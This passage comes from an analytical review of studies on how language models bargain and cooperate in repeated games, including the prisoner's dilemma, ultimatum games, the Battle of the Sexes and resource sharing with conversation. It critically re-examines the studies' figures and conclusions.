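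Affonso suggests that the steadier Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their explanations still mention fairness in round ten. He also allows that they may not have applied the relevant reasoning to these games. That reasoning takes little foresight, since, as Pal and colleagues point out, defecting in a known last round gives a higher payoff whatever a player believes about the partner. When they had five models play games of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and it did so only in the last round, so even GPT-5 did not carry the argument back to earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated throughout, even against GPT-5.

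An older Gemini model cooperated only 2.2 per cent of the time when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports that Gemini models in that study forgave less when the game was likely to end soon, and that the researchers described OpenAI's models as more trusting. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated fully in the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues, which suggests that this strong reaction to a short future does not appear in every version or under every prompt.

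Defection near the end of these games is weak evidence that models will demand more than half near the end of the demand game, because an equal split is still an equilibrium there even in the last round.

### New versions, different partners and other instructions

Affonso found large changes in cooperation between generations of models from the same developer. OpenAI's Mini models cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time in the GPT-4o generation, 38.5 per cent in GPT-4.1 and 6.3 per cent in GPT-5. The rate for its smaller Nano models fell from 15.1 per cent in GPT-4.1 to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3.

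His headline figure for OpenAI, a 33-fold fall in cooperation, comes from comparing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which differ in size as well as generation. By his own figures, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cuts cooperation eightfold and raises defection from about 50 to about 94 per cent, so he is wrong to warn that a company making this change would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The change is still serious for a company that relied on the older model's behaviour.

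The larger models do not follow either trend neatly. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 only 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro reached 56.2 per cent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 35.7 per cent. Claude Opus and Sonnet stayed near 70 per cent from version 4.5 to 4.6. Over the same step, Sonnet's cooperation in the final round rose from 32.2 to 58.9 per cent, so a model's strategy can change while its average stays stable.

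These rates also depend on whom a model played. The partners of Claude Opus 4.6, all fixed programs, cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds to which it responded. The partners of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, which included other models, did so in 50 per cent. Opus itself cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and Haiku 39.8 per cent, a gap Affonso attributes to training that makes more capable models more cooperative. But if Haiku had kept its own two reciprocity rates and its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds two to ten instead of 37 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for Opus. By this estimate, the partners account for nearly half of the gap. The estimate is rough because some partners cooperate only if the model does, but it shows why average rates from the two designs shouldn't be compared directly. GPT-5 Nano's average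 depends less on its partners, since it rarely cooperated whether they had cooperated or defected.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but rates also vary widely among models from the same developer. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8, while Anthropic's average is only 27 points above OpenAI's. Three of the seven developers contribute a single model each. A separate MATS study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions also reports substantial differences between families, but a buyer would still need to test the particular version.

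The profiles may also not hold in a market where agents keep changing partners, because Affonso's models faced the same partner throughout each game. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* reports that cooperation based on repetition drops sharply when partners vary.

Instructions can change a profile just as much. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost all the time. Llama 3.3 70B adopted grim trigger, while GPT-5 still cooperated under some conditions. Affonso had planned to vary goals and cover stories but did not do so at scale. A company would probably give a negotiating agent a similar instruction, as Potter and colleagues did when they told their models to maximise the money they received.

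## Repeated ultimatum games and the refusal of low offers

A player who retaliates gives up more in the ultimatum game than in the prisoner's dilemma. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, part of a fixed sum. The responder accepts or refuses, and after a refusal both get nothing. Unlike a player in the demand game, the responder knows the offer before replying.

A responder can retaliate only by refusing, because he can't make a counter-offer. If he refuses 20 out of 100, he gives up 20 and the proposer loses 80. A responder who plays once and cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. But human proposers offer 40 per cent of the sum on average, and human responders refuse 16 per cent of offers, according to the meta-analysis that Bin Tareaf (2026) uses for human benchmarks in *Benchmarking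 large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes refusing a low offer as a costly punishment that enforces a norm of fairness, and adds that a machine's refusal lacks this social meaning. Even without that meaning, a refusal in a repeated game may lead the proposer to offer more in the next round.

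### What a refusal can buy

Suppose a responder refuses an offer of *x*, and this raises each of the *m* remaining offers by *g*. His net gain is *gm* − *x*. If refusing 25 raises every later offer by 10, he comes out ahead when at least three rounds follow, which in a ten-round game means refusing no later than round seven. In round ten, there are no later offers to raise, so refusing makes sense only if he values the punishment itself.

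The calculation assumes that the proposer reacts to the responder. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, study a simplified game in which the proposer offers either half or a very small share while the responder simultaneously demands one of the two. If the players meet only once, low offers and low demands are stable in an evolving population, but equal splits are not. Repetition can make equal splits stable in longer games if proposers offer whatever the responder last demanded and responders always demand half, and in shorter games if both players copy their partner's last move.

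### Ten rounds in Light Society

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents Light Society, a framework for simulating very large populations of language-model agents. In a small side experiment, 300 pairs of agents, each with a proposer and a responder, played ten rounds of the ultimatum game with 100 units at stake in each round. Each agent played a particular person, based on a World Values Survey profile with details such as age, job and religion.

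The mean offer was 40.0 in the first round, close to the 41.0 in a separate single-round version, and fell to 26.9 in the tenth. The refusal rate rose to 19.0 per cent (57 refusals) in round seven, then dropped to about 2 per cent (about six refusals) by the end. By then the pairs lost very little to refusals, but the proposers kept nearly three-quarters of the sum on average.

The proposers may have learned how little they could offer without being refused. If responders never accept less than 30, a proposer who starts at 40 and lowers the offer by 2 after every acceptance reaches 28 in round seven, is refused, returns to 30 and stays there. Refusals peak and then vanish, although the minimum that responders accept has not changed. Responders may also have stopped refusing because it had not helped, and accepted in round ten what they had refused in round seven. Or they may have accepted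 because the game was nearly over, like the responder above who stops refusing 25 after round seven.

The averages for each round fit all of these explanations. Following individual pairs would help, because one could compare replies to the same offer in different rounds. If responders refuse an offer of 25 as often in round ten as in round seven, the change must come from the proposers. If they refuse it less often, the responders have changed too, but it would still be unclear whether they gave up or were reacting to the approaching end of the game. Telling these apart takes another experiment, for instance with games of twenty rounds. Responders reacting to the end would keep refusing for longer, while those who give up after a few fruitless refusals would do so at about the same point as before.

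Guan and colleagues don't say whether the players knew that round ten was the last. Their printed prompts for a seven-round trust game include the number of rounds, so the ultimatum players may also have known when their game would end.

Guan and colleagues also conclude that the agents give up money to punish unfair proposers, because they refused low offers far more often than high ones. But those refusal rates cover all ten rounds, and in the first nine an agent may refuse an offer to get more later. That motive disappears only in the last round, and only if the players know it is the last. If they did know, the last round gives little evidence that they were willing to punish, since nearly all of them accepted offers that averaged 27. Guan and colleagues describe the whole trajectory as consistent with repeated experiments on people, but they cite no such experiments.

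### How GPT-4 adjusted in 2023

An older experiment shows how agents adjust from one round to the next. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had two copies of GPT-4 divide 100 dollars in each of five rounds. The prompt told each copy to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs, thinks strategically and is either selfish or concerned with fairness. Each of the four pairings played 100 games.

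| Proposer, responder | Mean offer | Change after acceptance | Change after refusal | Refusal rate | Refusal rate after a lower offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 28.6 | −3.7 | +6.2 | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Selfish, fair | 30.9 | −3.1 | +4.9 | 17.8% | 36.6% |
| Fair, selfish | 38.8 | −1.6 | +4.0 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Fair, fair | 40.3 | −0.8 | +7.6 | 4.4% | 16.4% |

In every pairing, proposers offered less after an acceptance and more after a refusal. The rise of 4.0 for fair proposers with selfish responders is weak evidence because it is based on only three refusals in 500 rounds (0.6 per cent). The other pairings are good evidence that GPT-4 proposers tested how little they could offer without being refused, and the same behaviour could produce the decline in Light Society.

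Refusals peaked in the third round. According to the explanations that the model wrote with its decisions, many responders accepted unfair offers in the first two rounds because they expected better ones to follow, but after two rounds of falling offers they came to see refusal as necessary to negotiate better offers later.

By round three, refusing an offer was a poor investment. With a selfish proposer and a fair responder, refusing raised the next offer by about 8 dollars compared with accepting. If that difference lasted, a refusal in round three would bring in about 16 dollars over the two remaining rounds, roughly half of an average offer, while a refusal in round one would bring in about 32. This estimate is rough, since proposers may react more strongly when a very low offer is refused, but it suggests that responders who waited to see whether offers would improve used up most of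 the time in which a refusal could pay.

The peaks came at similar points relative to the length of the game, in round three of five and round seven of ten. Responders may have been planning around the end of the game, but the timing could also reflect how quickly offers fell. GPT-4's selfish proposers cut their offers by 3 to 4 dollars after each acceptance, while the mean offer in Light Society fell by only about 1.5 a round, so it took longer to reach a level that responders would refuse.

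### Thresholds written down before play

If responders state a threshold (the lowest offer they will accept) before the first round, researchers can more easily see whether they plan to give way near the end. In *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write strategies for "fair" and "greedy" players and then play five rounds over one dollar. In one setup, a single model wrote and played both sides. In the other, two separate agents played without knowing each other's personality. Each model played 40 games in each setup.

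In one game between two fair agents, the responder set a threshold of 40 cents and planned to consider 30 if the proposer had not offered enough by the final round. The proposer planned to offer 50 cents, go down to 40 after several acceptances and add 10 cents after any refusal. It offered 50 cents three times and 40 cents twice, reaching the responder's threshold without having seen it, and the responder accepted every offer.

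Another strategy, for a greedy responder, was to start with a threshold of 40 cents, lower it gradually if offers stayed low, and accept any positive amount in the last round because some gain is better than none. The same sentence contradicted this by setting the final threshold at 15 cents. A fair responder's stated strategy in the single-model setup was to refuse anything below 50 cents in all five rounds. The proposer offered 50 cents every time, so the responder never had to refuse a lower offer.

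Separate agents kept to their strategies in all 80 games. When a single GPT-4 played both sides, it broke them in five of 40 games according to the paper's results, but in only one according to its introduction. An agent can lower its threshold and still keep to its strategy if the strategy provides for it. The greedy responder's concession in round five was part of its plan from the start, although it would look like surrender in the record of play.

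Sreedhar and Chilton judged 87.5 per cent of the games between separate GPT-4 agents to be consistent with human behaviour, compared with 50 per cent when one GPT-4 played both sides. Their criteria partly determined these results. They expected responders to lower their thresholds if no offer had succeeded, and they counted a greedy responder as inconsistent if it accepted 50 cents or less in the first round, even though accepting earns more money in that round than refusing.

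### Alternating roles and assigned faces

When players alternate roles, a responder can retaliate against a low offer by refusing it, or by accepting it and making a low offer in the next round. *Kiss up, Kick down* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used four rounds with alternating roles to study how GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku behave when told that they are the character in a picture. The study generated 5,185 pictures of fantasy characters and had the models rate how aggressive each character looked, from 1 to 7.

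In the first experiment, the partner followed a script. It accepted every proposal, and its own offers were an even split in the first half of the game and only 25 of 100 dollars in the second half. When they proposed, both models kept about 63 dollars on average, and more when their character looked more aggressive. Aggressive characters were also more likely to accept the offer of 25, contrary to what earlier research found in people. Sun and colleagues suggest that a player who makes unfair offers may tolerate them more readily. For Claude 3 Haiku, however, the character's appearance explained almost none of the variation in acceptance.

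This design could have tested the end-of-game effect directly. The prompt announced four rounds, and the low offer came in round three in half of the games and in round four in the other half. A model that refuses 25 in round three but accepts it in round four is probably responding to the end of the game. Sun and colleagues averaged the two cases, which hides any difference between them.

In the second experiment, two copies of a model played each other and saw both pictures. GPT-4o kept 68.9 dollars on average when the most aggressive characters faced the least aggressive, and 51.8 when the roles were reversed. In one game, a goblin proposed 60–40 and then accepted 30 dollars from a black knight, saying that it would remember this. The goblin then did the opposite of reciprocating, answering the knight's greedy offer with a generous even split. The knight offered it 20 dollars in the final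 round.

GPT-4o also accepted lower offers from aggressive-looking opponents. Those opponents made lower offers, so the lowest offer it would accept may not have been any lower for them. The lowest offer a responder is seen to accept depends on which offers it gets, so an experimenter has to choose the offers to find its threshold.

### The same offers when refusing pays 40

Human-like refusals are hard to interpret because language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this game. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the largest model's acceptance rates closely followed human ones across offers from 0 to 10 dollars, while smaller models' rates did not depend on the size of the offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models refuse more often under induced sadness or disgust, as people do, and suggests that descriptions of such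 findings in the training data may explain this behavior. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), GPT-4 sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name in its reasoning.

To separate memory of the familiar human pattern from calculation, Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for refusing. A responder should then refuse any offer below 40 and accept any above it. People conventionally refuse offers below about a third of the sum, so the pattern and the calculation lead to different choices only for offers between roughly 30 and 40. When the models made the offers, seven of nine never made one in this range, so he presented responders with a fixed schedule of offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points. Twelve open-weight models faced each offer in twenty single-round games, both under the usual rules and with the 40 points for refusing.

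| Model | Threshold when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill | Refuses 10 to 37, accepts 40 and above |
| Qwen3-14B | Rises from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rises from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | Appears at 30, with none under the usual rules |
| Mistral-7B | Falls from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Falls from 33 to 10 |
| Three other models | Does not move |
| Qwen3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B | No threshold |

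Bin Tareaf judges that only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason at length, set its threshold where the payoffs require. This judgment may be slightly too harsh on Qwen2.5-7B. If its threshold of 40 means that it refused 40 and accepted 45, it lost no points, because accepting and refusing an offer of 40 yield the same number. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even an offer of 10 points when refusing guaranteed it 40.

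He reads Qwen3-32B's new threshold as a memorised human boundary. The model refused offers of 30 and below but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. But a model that was only repeating the human pattern should also have shown it under the usual rules, where Qwen3-32B had no threshold. It seems to have responded to refusal becoming worthwhile but set its threshold too low, perhaps because of the human figure.

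A model following a fixed human pattern would have a threshold near a third under both sets of rules, and one calculating payoffs would move its threshold from zero to about 40. Most of the twelve models did neither. An overall refusal rate would not show this. In the altered version, refusing is the better-paying choice for six of the nine offers, so a model that refused every offer would make the better choice 67 per cent of the time, more than the median of 61 per cent among the twelve.

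The result for reasoning comes from one small model, which completed only part of the benchmark, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. He also tested no frontier models, and larger models that reason before answering may do much better. A repeated game is harder, however, because the prompt doesn't give the value of a refusal. The responder has to estimate it from the proposer's earlier reactions and the number of rounds left, and a model that overlooks a stated payment of 40 is unlikely to estimate it well. Offering the same fixed amounts in an early round and in a known last round would show whether a model makes this estimate.

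## Taking turns when every good deal favours one side

In the demand game and the ultimatum game, the players can always split the total in half. The Battle of the Sexes is about the smallest bargaining problem in which every agreement favours one side. In the traditional story, a couple is planning an evening out. One prefers football and the other ballet, but both would rather go together than alone, and they choose at the same time. If both choose football, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

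Both agreements are equilibria, since a player who departs from either one alone gets nothing. In a third equilibrium, each player picks his own favourite with probability 10/17. The players then match in only 48 per cent of rounds and average about 4 points each, less than the 7 a player would get by always accepting the other's favourite.

| Ten rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Joint efficiency |
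|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 always yields | 100 | 70 | 100% |
| They alternate | 85 | 85 | 100% |
| Both randomise | 41 | 41 | 48% |
| Both insist on their favourite | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Alternation is therefore as efficient as one player always giving way, and it is also fair. Like an equal split in the demand game, it needs no threat to sustain it, even in the last round, because each round's agreement is an equilibrium by itself. Starting is hard because the players must settle whose favourite comes first without talking. If both begin with the other's favourite and then alternate, they will never choose the same option.

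People do manage to take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone with a related game, the Battle of the Exes, in which the players must avoid each other and one destination pays more than the other. Pairs took turns much more often in a dynamic version of the game, and some alternated almost perfectly.

### GPT-4 and a partner who alternates

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with these payoffs. The journal received the paper in December 2023, so the results aren't a guide to current systems. The prompt gave the payoffs, the record of play and the number of rounds, and labelled the options J and F. The models had to answer with a single token, which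 left no room for reasoning.

Akata and colleagues chose this game after running 1,224 games of many kinds, in which the models did worst when the players' interests partly diverged. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games with an outcome that was obviously best for both players, and 0.80 in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. Part of that gap comes from the measure, which divides a player's points by the most they could have earned if every round had gone their way. With payoffs of 10 and 7, a pair can average at most 0.85, even with perfect coordination.

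The more telling test paired GPT-4 with a program that alternates between the two options, as people often do, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds. Their choices matched in five rounds, earning GPT-4 50 points and the program 35. If GPT-4 had alternated too, each would have earned 85.

Refusing ballet once could have made sense. If GPT-4 had refused it in round two and the program had then switched to football for good, GPT-4 would have lost 7 points and gained 3 in each of the four later ballet rounds. But GPT-4 refused five times, even though it could no longer come out ahead after the second refusal, in round four.

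The result held when Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the currency and the cover story. When they gradually shifted the payoffs to make the other option more attractive, GPT-4 still did not alternate but repeated whichever option it now preferred.

### Predicting the move and ignoring it

To test whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, Akata and colleagues also asked it to predict the program's next move. It predicted the alternation correctly from round five on when it was playing, and from round three on when it only observed a game between two others. A player who acted on correct predictions from round five would have matched the program in three more rounds than GPT-4 did and earned 71 points. GPT-4 earned 35 points less than full alternation would have given it. It could reasonably lose 14 of those while learning the pattern, but it lost the other 21 by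 not acting on its predictions.

Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 began to alternate in round five and collected those 71 points. The method worked better in some pairings than in others. Player 1 prefers football and player 2 prefers ballet. The points follow from how often the players matched and how often player 1 chose football.

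| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rounds matched | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Alternating program | 5 | 50 and 35 |
| GPT-4, predicting first | Alternating program | 8 | 71 and 65 |
| GPT-4 | Always ballet | 6 | 42 and 60 |
| Always football | GPT-4 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, predicting first | 10 | 100 and 70 |
| GPT-4, predicting first | GPT-4, predicting first | 10 | 100 and 70 |

As the second player, the predicting version matched the alternating program in only three rounds, compared with five for plain GPT-4. It may have expected the program to repeat its last move, which is always wrong against a partner that alternates. All the rates are multiples of ten per cent, so each pairing probably played just one game, and neither the version's success as first player nor its failure as second is strong evidence alone.

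Plain GPT-4's behaviour also depended on which player it was. As player 1, it eventually gave way to a program that always chose ballet. As player 2, it held out for ten rounds against a program that always chose football and earned nothing, when yielding would have earned it 70 points. The sample prompts list player 1's favourite option first and player 2's second. That order, or something equally minor, may have decided whether GPT-4 yielded.

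Predicting first did not lead two models to take turns either. When two copies of a model both predicted first, they matched in every round, but always on football, so one earned 100 points and the other 70. A theoretical result in Kang (2026), *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, helps to explain this. Agents that predict only the next move and respond to it can be expected, under certain assumptions, to reach an equilibrium of the single round, but they should generally fail to sustain patterns that depend on rewards in later rounds. Kang reports that simulations with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games confirmed these predictions.

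Alternation in the Battle of the Sexes falls between the two cases. An agent that looks one move ahead can join in once it recognises the pattern, because matching its partner earns points in that round. But it has no reason to start alternating. If both players have been choosing football, the one who gets 7 each round would have to risk those points by choosing ballet, and only the prospect of later rounds could justify the risk.

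Reasoning at length before answering does not necessarily close the gap between reading a partner correctly and responding well. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines one round of a prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Early in its reasoning, the model correctly considered that its partner might be playing tit-for-tat. It then became preoccupied with being punished and exploited, rejected the idea and defected. Unlike GPT-4, which predicted correctly but ignored its prediction, this model acted on a wrong hypothesis after rejecting the right one. Asking for a prediction first would help only if the model kept to it.

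### People playing against GPT-4

Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds each of the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma. The participants knew their partner could be a person or a machine, but all of them played against GPT-4, either the plain version or the one that predicts first. They received a penny for each point, up to two pounds, on top of a fixed payment.

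In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher against the predicting version (regression estimate 0.74, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and both players chose the same option more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not change significantly. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

People's scores could also have risen because the predicting version gave way to them, which is mostly how it coordinated with plain GPT-4. Counting how often each pair both chose the person's favourite option, and how often they both chose GPT-4's, would show whether turn-taking or giving way explains the higher scores.

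### What newer models do

In later studies, some newer models coordinated better, though these studies measured something slightly different. *FAIRGAME* (2025) ran repeated Battle of the Sexes games in several languages and with different assigned personalities. All four of its models improved over the rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately, while Mistral Large was still somewhat misaligned and Llama 3.1 405B was largely uncoordinated.

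In the ten-round game in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), coordination rose only slightly when models could exchange messages, and it stayed below the level they reached without them. This is surprising, because a single message is enough to propose taking turns. Messages may give each side a chance to argue for its own favourite. The results varied widely between languages and models, and the study used fewer runs for this game, so the finding needs repeating.

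*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* has the broadest recent sample, with coordination rates ranging from 62 to 85 per cent across 25 models. Affonso regards this as convergence because cooperation rates varied far more. However, the coordination rates cover coordination games as a group, and some of those games are much easier than the Battle of the Sexes.

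A match rate also cannot show whether a convention is fair. A pair that alternates and a pair in which one side always yields both match in every round, but the side that always yields earns 15 points less over ten rounds than it would by alternating. Researchers could easily report how often each player got its favourite and whether the players took turns. Until they do so for current models, better coordination is no evidence that the models have learned to alternate. The models also rarely alternate when they share resources over four rounds and can talk to each other.

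### Do aligned models predict what people do?

Researchers often use language models as stand-ins for people, and nearly always use aligned models, which developers have trained further to give answers people approve of. A base model is the same model before that training, when it has only learned to continue text. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned open-weight models on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games.

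Shapira and colleagues showed the models the rules and the record up to a human decision, without having them play. They measured the probability that each model gave to each possible choice, then correlated these probabilities with what the people had done. They counted a comparison only if both models put at least 80 per cent of their probability on valid choices and at least one of them reached a correlation of 0.3.

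| Human decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating-offers bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, from the second round | 82 | 4 |
| Repeated matrix games, all rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Battle of the Sexes, rounds 8 to 10 | 93 | 18 |

The bargaining data consist of 1,788 decisions to accept or reject an offer. The matrix games are the ones that Akata and colleagues' 195 participants played. Base models predicted people's choices better than aligned models in both, and telling the models to be selfish, fair or emotional hardly changed the result in bargaining. Aligned models predicted better in the first round, when there was no history to react to.

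Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment pushes models toward what people endorse and away from the retaliation and reciprocity that build up over a game. They also cite a separate set of one-shot games, in which aligned models won 57 comparisons to 14. This evidence is less secure, because the appendix lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model on those games. These are too low for any pair to qualify under the study's own criteria, so the count can't be reproduced from the appendix. The reversal within bargaining does not depend on the one-shot games.

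Base models can also beat aligned models by a wide margin and still predict people's choices poorly. In bargaining, no qualifying base model reached a correlation of 0.5, so even the best accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in people's choices. Many aligned models were near zero, and some were negative. The aligned Llama 3.1 70B scored −0.27, while its base version scored 0.39. Alignment also makes models more certain of a single answer, which may lower their correlation with varied human decisions even when they have the right tendency.

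This result is a reason not to treat a convention among aligned models as a forecast of what people would settle on. An opening demand of half may resemble human behaviour more closely than the responses that follow it. For example, responders in Light Society stop refusing low offers after round seven, but it would be risky to infer that people would too. The study behind this result cannot settle such cases, because predicting a person's choice is a different task from making one's own. Its human players also faced language models rather than other people, so their decisions are weak evidence about the conventions two people would form. Aligned models are still the ones to study for predicting how commercial agents will bargain, since companies deploy them.

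By contrast, *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce human behaviour in the aggregate without assigned personas. Both findings can be true, because an average doesn't show how individuals respond to each other. In the Battle of the Sexes, if half the players always insist on their favourite option and half always yield, the group chooses favourites as often as one in which everyone takes turns.

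## Sharing resources over four rounds with conversation

In most of the games so far, the models could not talk to each other. Conversation should help, because players can explain what they need and agree on who takes what before anyone commits. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied this with a repeated game in which two models buy from one limited supply. They ran 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, pairing each model with a copy of itself and with both others.

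### A shared supply and private projects

In each round, ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold are for sale. Each player has a budget of 18, enough for 18 wood, 12 stone or 6 gold, and may buy no more than two of the three resources. Players earn points by completing projects that require particular resources. Each player has three projects, which the other cannot see.

Each player sends up to five messages and then submits its purchases without seeing the other's. If their combined requests exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round. The game is a demand game over several goods at once, in which neither player knows at first what the goods are worth to the other. After each round, each player sees what the other bought but not how many points it earned.

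In one scenario, the first player earns 9 points for every three stone. The second earns 9 points for three stone and one wood, and 4 points for two stone. Their other projects are worth little. There are only ten stone, and each player could earn 27 points with nine of them if the other left the stone alone.

| Stone bought | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
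| 6 and 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 and 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 9 and 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yao and colleagues measure the conflict between two players with a compatibility ratio, M/C. M is the highest total the players can earn together, and C is the sum of what each could earn if the other bought nothing. Here M is 29 and C is 27 + 27 = 54, so the ratio is 0.54. In another scenario, one player can earn 20 points with all the stone while the other earns 20 with all the wood. Neither needs the other's resource, so M and C are both 40 and the ratio is 1. The study used scenarios with ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

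The joint optimum is a demanding standard when goals conflict. To reach 29 points in the first scenario, one player must accept 2 points while the other gets 27. The prompt tells each model to maximise its own reward over all rounds, so the player who would get 2 points has good reason to refuse. A pair that settles on 18 and 9 misses the optimum by only 2 points, and neither player has necessarily made a mistake. At a ratio of 1, players don't have this reason to refuse, because the joint optimum gives both of them as much as they could earn alone.

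Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios in which every model, when shown both players' projects, found the best joint allocation on its first attempt. Failures during play are therefore unlikely to come from the arithmetic alone, although working out an allocation is harder when the information arrives in pieces during a negotiation.

### What conversation adds

To measure the value of talk, Yao and colleagues also had each model play a copy of itself without any messages.

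| M/C | Efficiency, silent | Efficiency, with talk | Rounds without a clash, silent | Rounds without a clash, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Under strong conflict, talk raised joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent, mostly by preventing clashes. In rounds without a clash, silent pairs collected about 83 per cent of the best total, compared with 91 per cent for pairs that talked.

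The silent pairs could easily have avoided clashes, since both players knew the supply and each could have claimed no more than half of each resource. In three of the strong-conflict scenarios that Yao and colleagues list, this rule would have earned 76, 95 and 100 per cent of the best total, without either player knowing anything about the other's projects. Silent pairs averaged 18 per cent and talking pairs 63. An equal split would thus have been a good convention for these models, but the silent pairs did not adopt it, probably because each model went for its own best project.

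*MT-PingEval* (2026) found less benefit from conversation. Models generally failed to improve, and often got worse, when they could spread the same amount of text over more turns. The two results are compatible because some communication is much better than none when players would otherwise collide, but extra turns don't help if players use them to apologise and agree uncritically, as the models in that benchmark did.

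In the sharing game, the players need at least three messages to be sure of the best allocation. One player describes its projects, the other proposes an allocation, and the first confirms that it works. Five messages each should be enough for this, but perhaps not for an argument about who concedes.

### Mixed pairs and copies of one model

The table shows joint efficiency for each pair at the three compatibility ratios, and how often the pair clashed or reached the joint optimum at a ratio of 0.5.

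| Pair | Efficiency, 0.5 | Efficiency, 0.8 | Efficiency, 1.0 | Clashes, 0.5 | Optimum, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, self-play | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% | 22.7% | 38.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, self-play | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, self-play | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% | 10.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% | 16.9% | 31.9% |
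| Qwen and Sonnet | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

Under strong conflict, Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini did better together than either did with a copy of itself. GPT-5 Mini also did better with Qwen than with its copy, while Qwen and Sonnet only matched two copies of Sonnet. As goals became more compatible, Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini's lead over two copies of GPT-5 Mini shrank from 11.6 to 3.9 points, and both pairs that included Qwen fell behind two copies of Qwen's partner.

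Yao and colleagues suggest that pairing models with different habits helps when goals conflict. The benefit comes from fewer clashes rather than better allocations. In rounds without a clash, all six pairs earned between 88 and 93 per cent of the best total at a ratio of 0.5, and no mixed pair reached the optimum as often as GPT-5 Mini did with its copy. Two copies may clash more because they make the same claims and stand firm at the same moments, whereas a more accommodating model can yield to a firm one. If so, the accommodating model may be giving up points to avoid clashes. The joint figures don't show whether this happens, but the published game records should contain each player's points.

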